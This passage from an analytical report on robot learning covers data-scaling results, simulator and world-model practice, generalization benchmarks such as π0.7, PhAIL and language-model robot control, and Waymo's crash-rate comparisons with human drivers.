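The formula makes progress look smoother than it was. The four measured errors were 0.180, 0.174, 0.124 and 0.117, so about four-fifths of the improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. Four measurements with one large drop are weak evidence for a law, and too weak to justify extrapolating it to billions of hours.

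### Success on real tasks

Prediction error is easy to measure, but a robot's owner cares whether the robot completes its task. A movement that is 5 millimetres off does no harm in mid-air but may ruin a grasp. Still, prediction error and task success seem to be related. NVIDIA (2026) trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found that its prediction error fell steadily with more data and correlated strongly with its performance on real robots.

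Generalist trained GEN-0 on up to 270,000 hours of data from people handling objects, mostly in homes, warehouses and workplaces. A version with 1 billion adjustable numbers soon stopped improving, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining led to more successes, even with only 5.6 hours of data from the task itself. The highest success rates, up to 99%, also required more than 550 hours of task data.

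Generalist trained its successor, GEN-1, on over 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore while they worked. It used robot data only in the final stage, about one hour per task. On tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, average success was 19% for a model without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1, though Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Most of GEN-1's improvement probably came from the new methods Generalist introduced with it, including reinforcement learning, because it had less than twice as much data as GEN-0, and on Dyna's curve doubling the data cuts prediction error by only 5%.

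*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives a cleaner test, because only the amount of pretraining data changed. Xiaomi had people collect over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers, but limited computing power kept its scaling tests to about 20,000 hours. After pretraining, each model trained on the same robot data and then did four tidying and packing jobs in rooms it had never seen, with unfamiliar objects. Success was 26% without the gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. Success also rose with model size. With 20,000 hours of recordings, it was 61% for a model with 2.6 billion adjustable numbers, 75% for one with 5.1 billion and 79% for one with 10.5 billion.

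DYNA-2's success curve extends the furthest, to a million hours of data. The average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53% with successively larger amounts of data, after Dyna gave each version up to 10 hours of robot data per task. The versions with up to 100,000 hours never turned a key in a lockbox, but the million-hour version did so 90% of the time. If all 14 tasks count equally, that task accounts for more than 6 of the 8 points gained in the last step, so the other 13 hardly improved on average. A smooth average can therefore hide sudden jumps on individual tasks, and it is a poor guide to when a robot will acquire a particular skill.

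Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that more pretraining had raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to 80–90%. The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, attributes this figure to a single task and notes that Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, because 27 of the 39 prediction tasks come from a public dataset.

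Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, published their data and models, so others can check their curve. They pretrained a world-action model, built on a video model with 5 billion adjustable numbers, on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video. Each version then learned 50 simulated tasks from 50 robot demonstrations apiece. In place of a power law, they fitted

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

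where b is the number of percentage points gained from ten times the data. In a first series of tests, which went up to 10,000 hours, b was 4.4 in the scenes the robot had trained in, 15.9 with new backgrounds, and 10.2 when the lighting, clutter and table height changed as well. Human video mostly made the robot better at coping with change.

The same pattern appeared on a real robot across four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk. Pretraining on all 50,000 hours raised success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions, and from 2.5% to 67.5% with a different tablecloth or lighting. Each figure comes from 40 trials, but the second gain is much too large to be luck.

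| Model | Source of pretraining data | Prediction error tested up to | Success tested up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Wearable devices | 270,000 hours | 270,000 hours, on real robots |
| DYNA-2 | First-person video | 1,000,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours, on real robots |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Handheld grippers | 20,000 hours | 20,000 hours, on real robots |
| Open-HumanWAM | First-person video | – | 50,000 hours, in simulation |

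Better methods can greatly reduce the amount of data a robot needs. Ma and colleagues changed their model so that it first generated video of what would happen next, then used that video to choose movements. They also changed how the model represented movements. With 100 hours of human video, the new design's success rate with new backgrounds was 49.1%, compared with 25.2% for the original. At a gain of 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in video, the original would have needed about 30 times as much video to catch up.

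Dyna's results also show the effect of a better method. After the same amount of training, DYNA-2 met the quality standard 87% of the time at a customer's site where neither it nor its predecessor had trained, compared with 46% for the predecessor. Dyna Robotics first announced that DYNA-2 completed tasks 1.55 times as often in the company's wider tests. It later issued a correction, saying that both models completed 99.9% of tasks and that DYNA-2 did work good enough for a customer 1.55 times as often.

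### How far the curves can be extended

Estimates based on Xiaomi's results depend heavily on the choice of formula. The success rate rose by 22 percentage points between 2,500 and 20,000 hours of data, or about 24 points per tenfold increase. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 99% at about 200,000 hours.

The same results also fit a power law, in which the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, or by about 19% with each doubling of the data. If failures kept falling at that rate, the robot would need about 800 million hours of data to reach 99% success. The two formulas predict 68% and 69% success at 10,000 hours, and Xiaomi measured 69%. The existing tests therefore don't show whether reaching 99% would take less data than Generalist already has or more than a thousand times as much.

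The smaller figure is probably too optimistic, because success cannot exceed 100% and a straight line must therefore flatten at some point. The larger figure depends on the assumption that methods stop improving, which is unlikely. The fleet experiments also suggest that practice may be a much more efficient way to remove the last failures than more pretraining. However, Humanoid's prediction that practice will reach 99.9% also comes from extending a curve.

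### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, made the best-known argument that robots lack data. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots and their operators had collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on.

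Goldberg did not see an easy way around this. Teleoperation is slow, and simulators are unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but extracting exact hand movements from it is very hard. Goldberg still expects learning from data to win eventually. He proposes combining it with traditional engineering, so that robots soon become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data while they do it.

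Others expect faster progress. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are among those who think that training on large datasets will give humanoids the skills of surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Generalist answered the argument more directly, under the heading "Robotics Is No Longer Limited By Data". Its 270,000 hours equal 31 years of continuous recording, and it was adding over 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,700 years. DYNA-2's million hours equal 114 years. Goldberg's estimate of how fast companies could collect data was therefore out of date within months, but most of the new data are recordings of people, whereas he was counting data that include a robot's own motor commands.

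The target of 100,000 years is the weaker part of his argument. It is based on the amount of data used to train language models, and nobody has shown that robots need the same amount. They may need less, because they can start from models already trained on web data, or more, because text leaves out most of what matters in handling objects.

A large fleet could reach the target anyway. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 100,000 years is 876 million hours. If 10,000 robots each work 16 hours a day, they log

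10,000 × 16 × 365 ≈ 58 million hours a year

and together they need 15 years. With 100,000 robots it takes 18 months. The difficulty is getting that many robots into work in the first place, since customers will only pay for robots that are already useful. Goldberg's plan starts with narrow jobs for this reason.

### Repeated hours and varied hours

A robot's ten-thousandth hour at one job probably teaches it much less than its first, but the fleet calculation counts every hour equally. Goldberg notes that most industrial robots do extremely repetitive work such as welding car bodies, so their recordings would add little. Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, or about one package for every seven seconds of data. The packages differ, but the robots only sort them and never have to open one.

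Ma and colleagues tested the value of variety directly by building two series of training sets. Both series ended in the same 5,000 hours of video, which covered 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. In one series, even the 100-hour set covered all of these tasks and scenes. In the other, the 100-hour set covered only 62 tasks and 222 scenes, and larger sets covered more.

Success rose with more hours of data even without new tasks, but it rose faster when the variety of tasks grew too. In tests with new backgrounds, the difference was 4.7 points per tenfold increase in hours. Both series ended at the same place, so the steeper line started lower. The fitted lines suggest that success was about 8 points lower with 100 hours from fewer tasks than with 100 hours spread over all of them.

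Generalist also says that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is more limited. It compared models pretrained on eight different datasets, and their prediction errors differed by less than 5%. Generalist did not give the datasets' sizes, so the comparison doesn't show what effect more data would have had.

If only one hour in ten of a fleet's work contained anything new, 10,000 robots would need 150 years to collect Goldberg's total, and 100,000 robots would need 15. A company could do better by choosing which data to keep and giving its robots varied jobs. A thousand robots in a thousand homes may well provide more useful experience than ten thousand in identical warehouses.

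### Practice in simulators

Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes how Skild had its S1 model play over 140 years (about 1.2 million hours) of simulated football. The model first practised dribbling and kicking in separate drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. It then played against recent versions of itself, with goals as the only reward. In this stage it learned to tackle, shield the ball from an opponent and get up after a fall. Skild reports that the model can play against people and other robots on a real pitch.

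Skild did not say how much computing power the training took, and its announcement does not show that football made S1 better at paid work. Football also rarely requires a two-legged player to handle soft or delicate objects, which are the main weakness of simulators. topicqueue describes GAUGE, a test that compared three widely used physics simulators with measurements of real objects. None was accurate across all 14 types of task, and the largest errors came with sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects.

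### Practice in learned world models

Robots can also practise in a world model. It learns from video how scenes change, so nobody has to write down the physics of cotton. But it has to predict the results of bad movements as well as good ones, because a robot that is still learning will make many of both.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, using six world models trained on expert demonstrations. They gave each model a starting scene and a series of commands, then compared the video it generated with the result of running the same commands in a conventional simulator. The models were less accurate when the commands differed from an expert's. The error in the position and angle of the robot's grippers grew by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres. More of the videos also had visible faults, such as an arm that blurred or vanished,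 although some of the wrong videos looked plausible.

Errors like these could seriously mislead a robot. If a careless grasp succeeds in the generated video, the robot earns the reward and learns to grasp carelessly. Training the world models on a wider range of movements, including failures, reduced the errors. For *DreamDojo*, a world model first trained on 44,000 hours of human video, the average error fell from 2.1 centimetres to 1.5, which is still too large for plugging in a cable.

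Chen and colleagues also trained the model on how a change in the commands should change the video. Robots that practised in the resulting world model did better on four real tasks than robots that practised in one trained only on expert demonstrations. 1X, which makes humanoids, also reports that its world model improves with recordings of robots' own attempts, and that robots' results in the model correlate strongly with their results in real tests. World models can therefore help robots learn more from the same amount of real experience, but training these models still requires data from real robots' mistakes.

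### What human video leaves out

Video of people is more varied than robot data and far cheaper. Ma and colleagues found that pretraining a model on 1,000 hours of human video worked better than pretraining it on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with success rates of 48.2% and 45.6% against new backgrounds. This counts against Goldberg's view that movements extracted from video are too imprecise to be reliable for training. Rough estimates of the movements still helped, although the team discarded over half of its original 104,000 hours of video, partly because of hands out of view and tracking errors.

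The movement estimates matter a lot. When Ma and colleagues trained on 1,000 hours of video without them, the success rate with new backgrounds stayed at about 13%. When half the video had estimates, the rate reached 34.8% after the same amount of training. Dyna describes DYNA-2 as learning from "pure video", but its training also used estimates of wrist position and grip.

Unlabeled video seems to work better as a supplement. When Dyna added 50,000 hours of it to 50,000 hours of video with movement estimates, prediction error on robots fell from 0.34 to 0.12. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, with no record of the movements, improved a trained model's performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms.

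A camera also can't record how hard a hand squeezes. Ma and colleagues' data reduce each hand to its position, its angle and the gap between thumb and forefinger, so a firm grip on a jar and a light grip on an egg of the same width look identical. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) lists friction and touch among the messy realities that physical work depends on. A robot can learn from video where to put its fingers, but it has to learn how hard to press from touch sensors or its own attempts.

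One compromise is to train on both robot data and human video. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 14,600 hours of robot data and another on the same data plus 45,900 hours of human video. They then tested both models on 20 tasks with a real robot, without further training, using a picture to show the result they wanted. Adding the human video raised average success from 20.0% to 30.5%.

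## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and places

To match humans across a broad range of work, a robot must handle jobs and places nobody has prepared it for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put robots' success rate on household tasks at 12%. In several newer tests of unfamiliar conditions, the best models succeed in between half and four-fifths of attempts. But "unfamiliar" means very different things in different tests, and success rates fall quickly when a task has many steps or needs fine finger control.

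### Kinds of novelty

For a robot that has learned to fold T-shirts on one table, a shirt made of slippery fabric is a new object, a stranger's bedroom is a new room, and a heavier pair of arms is a new body. If the robot can also open drawers, folding a shirt and putting it in a drawer is a new combination of known skills. Sewing on a button is a new skill, because nothing in the robot's training resembles pushing a needle through cloth.

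A robot's success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence that it can cope with another. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls transfer to new settings the main bottleneck for robots, and advises against assuming a robot can do this unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

It also matters whether the robot's makers know the task in advance. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges, such as buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But the company knew the tasks beforehand and trained specialist models for some of them. Holson also warned that a different table or different lighting can disrupt such robots.

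### Prompts that describe how to do a task

Physical Intelligence ran some of the most detailed tests of how a robot handles unfamiliar situations on a model it released in April 2026, which Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7*. This vision-language-action model has about 5 billion adjustable numbers. Most such models train with a short instruction like "fold the shirt", which doesn't specify how fast, how neatly or by what method to do the task.

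π0.7's training prompts contain much more. They give the overall task and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler". They can include pictures of how the scene should look a moment later, from up to three cameras. They also state how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, whether the robot made a mistake, and whether the commands refer to its joints or its grippers. The researchers randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the model also works with incomplete prompts.

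These labels make bad data useful. If quick, neat folds and slow, clumsy ones all carry the same instruction, the policy tends to learn something in between. With labels, it can learn from both, and operators can then ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. Recap's "positive" label works in much the same way. When the researchers added slower and worse laundry demonstrations, the model trained with labels kept improving, while the one trained without them sometimes got worse.

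The pictures come from a separate world model with 14 billion adjustable numbers. While the robot works, this model uses the current scene to generate images of what the next step should achieve. It makes new ones when the step changes, or after four seconds.

On familiar tasks, a single π0.7 model matched the specialist models trained separately with Recap to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes, and it had higher throughput on mixed laundry and boxes. Part of this skill came from the specialists, because π0.7's training data included their practice attempts. The model did worse when the researchers left out all the data from robots' own attempts. One network can therefore learn skills that previously needed several, and a specialist's practice can improve the general model.

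### Unfamiliar homes

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions, such as rearranging objects or cleaning up a spill. The robot followed far more of them with π0.7 than with the company's two previous models.

The researchers also gave π0.7 instructions that contradicted its training data, in which robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, earlier models often still sorted the items the usual way, while π0.7 mostly followed the instruction. It needed the generated pictures to do another reversed task, moving food from the microwave back to the fridge.

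Varied training data matter most in unfamiliar conditions. When Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, without recordings of other robots in many different homes, the share of instructions the robot followed fell from 86% to 66% in familiar conditions and from 94% to 33% in unfamiliar ones.

The humanoid maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had not trained. It completed 56% of whole tasks, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining. That gap is too large to be luck, even if each version made only one attempt per home. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes how the company has been gathering household video for pretraining with Brookfield, a property company that owns over 100,000 homes.

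Whole-task success is a strict measure, because a robot that carries out four instructions and fails the fifth gets no credit. It is also what an owner would care about, since someone who gave this robot five jobs a day would have to step in about twice.

### Folding shirts with different arms

A robot with a different body may need to move differently to do the same task. Ai and colleagues had collected most of their folding data on small, light arms, and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. They then tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with the UR5e arms.

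People operating the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the big arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits how those arms reach over the table, so it was not just replaying the movements it had learned. The generated pictures also helped, probably because they showed how a half-folded shirt should look in the larger grippers.

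For comparison, ten experienced teleoperators tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms.

| | Shirts folded successfully | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| Teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

This is good evidence that a skill can move between robots, with two qualifications. π0.7 had already trained on other tasks with the UR5e arms, so only the combination of a known task and a known robot was new. The people were also making their first attempts and would probably have improved within an hour, and the test doesn't show whether π0.7 would have improved too.

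The result could save a lot of work, because companies could collect demonstrations on cheap, light arms that are easy to operate, then use the learned skill on expensive industrial ones.

### Cooking a sweet potato

π0.7 could do some short new tasks immediately, although the researchers had collected no robot data for them. It pressed the plunger on a French press, wiped headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan.

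The robot needed coaching for longer tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person told it what to do at each stage: grasp the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. The robot could do the job with this coaching, though a single request to cook a sweet potato would not have worked. It did much better than earlier models, which often failed to follow the instructions.

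The researchers used the recorded instructions to train a separate planning policy, which replaced the human coach by giving π0.7 the same kind of step-by-step instructions. On five tasks, including the air fryer, the robot did roughly as well with this planner as with a live coach. Coaching took much less work than recording a set of demonstrations because nobody had to teleoperate the robot. Coaching also resembles how people teach each other, although most adults could work out how to use an air fryer on their own.

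Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often over 90% on tasks the model has seen and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. But they acknowledge that they can't be sure what is truly unseen. For example, their robot data contained no air fryer episodes, but similar appliances appeared in human video and in data from other groups. In such a large dataset, a robot may also have done most of a "new" task while performing a different one.

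They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because recombining old skills is what makes a general robot useful. That is fair for household work, much of which consists of grasping, opening, pouring and wiping. It supports less well the idea that robots can acquire a skill whose parts they have never encountered, such as sewing.

Variety in the data clearly contributed to the remixing. When the researchers removed the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on new short tasks than when they removed the same amount at random.

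### Learning from one video

Coaching takes a patient person, but Skild's S1, the model that also learned football in simulation, works from a video of someone doing the job. *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) describes this method as in-context learning, meaning that the video becomes part of the model's input. The robot then attempts the task without any change to its network. The jobs include potting a plant and flipping pancakes, and some last up to ten minutes, according to Mossalgue in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*.

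Skild compared two versions of its model that had the same design, computing power and up to 100,000 hours of training data. One received a video of the task and the other a written instruction. eesel AI's *Skild AI S1* gives their scores on tasks lasting four to eight minutes. On familiar tasks, the video version scored 96% and the text version 89%. On unfamiliar tasks, they scored 66% and 9%, respectively.

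The task was harder for the text version, because a short instruction doesn't explain how to pot a plant. A fairer comparison would have used a model given step-by-step instructions, as π0.7 was with the air fryer. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because Skild released neither the model nor a paper, as van Weelie (2026) points out in *Skild AI launches S1*.

It matters a lot what the 66% measures. Van Weelie presents it as success on tasks, but it appears to be an average per step. If each step independently succeeds 66% of the time and the robot can't recover from a failure, its chance of finishing a ten-step task is

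0.66^10 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%.

That may be too pessimistic. If Skild counts every step after the first failure as a failure too, an average of 66% over ten steps means the robot has about a 92% chance of success on each step it reaches and finishes about 45% of its tasks. If 66% were the success rate for whole ten-step tasks, the robot would need about a 96% chance of success on each step.

S1 is still the closest of these systems to human-level learning, because it gets no more instruction than a person would. But most adults could pot a plant after watching one video, while S1 would often fail partway through if its success rate applies to each step rather than the whole task.

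### How PhAIL compares robots with people

Companies usually test their own robots on tasks they have chosen. PhAIL, a public leaderboard run by Positronic Robotics, tests different companies' models on the same robot. In its simple first task, an arm with a two-fingered gripper moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. The staff running the tests did not know which model was controlling the arm.

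Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, scores each model by its human-relative throughput, which is

average time per item for a teleoperator ÷ average time per item for the model.

The calculation caps the time for each item at 240 seconds and counts any item the robot loses as 240. In a simplified example, a robot that places one spoon in 20 seconds and knocks the next onto the floor averages 130 seconds. Dividing a teleoperator's average of about 10.5 seconds by 130 gives the robot a score of about 8%. Arkhangelskiy calculates the score separately for each of the four types of object and then averages the results.

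The table combines these scores with the speeds and completion rates in *Introducing PhAIL*, Positronic's announcement from March 2026.

| Who or what did the picking | Items per hour | Items completed | Human-relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 13.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 13.3% |
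| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 6.4% |

These are poor results for a familiar task. Even the best model needed a person's help about every four minutes. None of the models could do the task zero-shot, so Arkhangelskiy had fine-tuned them all on the same 13 hours of demonstrations, which included all four types of object. He used each model's standard training method, and more careful tuning might have raised the scores.

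Small changes in the layout also hurt performance. When the staff put the camera and the target bin on opposite sides, the other bin blocked part of the view, and GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. Positronic found that the models did best with spoons, which had the most training data, and worse with scissors and batteries, which had the least. But the tests used only four types of object, and batteries may be harder to grip.

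By November 2026, the fastest model on the leaderboard made 3.08 successful picks a minute, while a human teleoperator made 1.83. But the model's reliability was 71.2%, compared with 94.7% for the teleoperator. If reliability means the share of attempted picks that succeed, the model failed about 1.2 times a minute and the teleoperator about once every ten minutes. Someone would have to deal with those failures, so the slower human might still be more useful.

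The teleoperator's speed also fell, from 5.5 picks a minute in March to 1.83 in November. People are unlikely to have become three times slower, so the task or the way of counting must have changed. The models clearly gained on the teleoperator, but comparing speeds directly between the two tables would give a misleading measure of progress.

### Why a teleoperator is an easy opponent

In March, people moved four times as many items with their bare hands as they did by teleoperating the robot. A teleoperator works through a slow arm and a two-fingered gripper, and can't feel an item start to slip. If bare hands were also four times as fast as teleoperation in the November test, a person would make about 7.4 picks a minute by hand, and the fastest model would be about 40% as fast.

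Comparing robots with teleoperators is still useful because both use the same body, so the comparison shows how well the policy controls it. A policy that beats every teleoperator may have little left to learn from human demonstrations on that robot, and closing any remaining gap with people using their bare hands would require a better body, better sensors or further practice. But a company deciding whether to replace a warehouse worker needs to know how the robot compares with a person working by hand.

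Small tests can also make models look more different than they are. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 well-known studies of robot models and found that most made only 10 to 20 attempts per condition, while measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 attempts. In his own data, three different models came first under different reasonable measures.

Testing a robot's breadth requires more tasks as well as more attempts. RoboChallenge tests models on 30 everyday tasks with physical robots. In January 2026, People's Daily Online's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reported that only one model, Spirit v1.5, had a success rate above 50%. It scored 66 but completed just 50.3% of its attempts.

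### Language models as robot controllers

General language models can already explain what an air fryer is for and plan a meal. If they could also control a robot's body, robots might handle a wider range of tasks without huge collections of robot data, but early results were weak. In late 2025, researchers at Andon Labs used language models to direct a robot vacuum in an office, with tasks such as finding a package of butter. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%. The robot handled its own movements, so the models' failures were mostly in navigating and deciding what to do.

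By November 2026 language models were much better at this. In its AA-Robotics-Sim benchmark, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could carry over only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The benchmark therefore tests learning from brief experience as well as existing knowledge.

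In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first among nine models, with 71.0 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. The scores include partial credit, and Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus.

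Handling objects went much worse. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the nine models put a total of five dishes in the rack. They got boxes onto shelves only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. In a separate test, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although the testers had told them it was fragile.

Robots' Last Exam, another simulated benchmark, suggests that much of the difficulty comes from controlling a robot's body. It has 16 complete jobs from places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. When the models controlled two free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs. When they controlled a two-armed robot with realistic joints, none of the nine models finished any, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Fable did better on short, separate tasks, completing 46 out of 80, so the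 length of the jobs was a problem too.

On other tests, language models have beaten specialized robot models. The leading system on RoboLab, NVIDIA's benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, is an agent built around a language model. It succeeded 86.0% of the time, against 49.2% for the best vision-language-action model. GPT-6 Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The specialized models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the winner.

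These results also depend on the software between the language model and the motors. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that language models mostly failed when they directly controlled a robot's joints, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a similar pattern when language models write control programs. RoboArchitect's large gains also came from rewriting the program around a policy.

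The company Robocurve measured how this software affected physical arms. GPT-6.2 Astra had to stand three bottles upright, first with the original controls and then with new ones that let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports the results.

| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
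| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both tests used the same model, so it became four times faster without getting any smarter. With only ten attempts in each test, the difference in success could conceivably be luck, but the savings in time and money are very large. A low score for a language model may therefore partly reflect clumsy controls, which engineers can fix quickly. Even with the better controls, the robot took 80 seconds per bottle, while most people could stand up all three in a few seconds.

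## Records of robots at work

Robots that work for customers run for much longer than benchmark tests do, and they meet conditions that no benchmark includes. Driverless cars have by far the largest record, and in several American cities they now injure people much less often than human drivers do. Robots that handle objects have far shorter records, and people still regularly step in to help them.

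### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1,023, so Waymo had 82% fewer. Both figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

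Waymo calculates the human figure from police crash records and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven, then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Finally, it raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that last step, the reduction would be about 74%.

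The table shows the main types of injury crash. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from Waymo's counts, assuming the human figures are exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
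| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo improved least on front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its total. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over being hit from behind. The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

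Serious injuries are rarer, so the estimate is less precise. Waymo's cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, against about 58 expected from human drivers. That is a 95% reduction, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

### Independent checks

Waymo has a stake in these results. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas.

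The researchers' main problem was deciding what counts as a crash. Driverless car companies had to report even scratches to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper to anyone. So the researchers read the description of every incident, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and counted every "maybe" as a yes.

Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for people, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). The result depends heavily on the filter. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample would have made Waymo look almost twice as bad as people, while counting only the 25 definite cases would have made it look 88% better. The first comparison would be unfair because it would compare Waymo's scratches with crashes that people reported to the police. For injury crashes, where less depends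 on judgement, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 3% worse than people, but it had only two crashes there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

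In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its taxis work, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's own reported rate of 0.67 is still 47% lower than the IIHS figure. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size.

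Empty cars make driverless taxis look safer than their driving alone would. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using crashes from all the driverless operators that report to the government. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, in 44% of those where the driverless car had passengers, and in 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. But they don't explain the whole improvement, because Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

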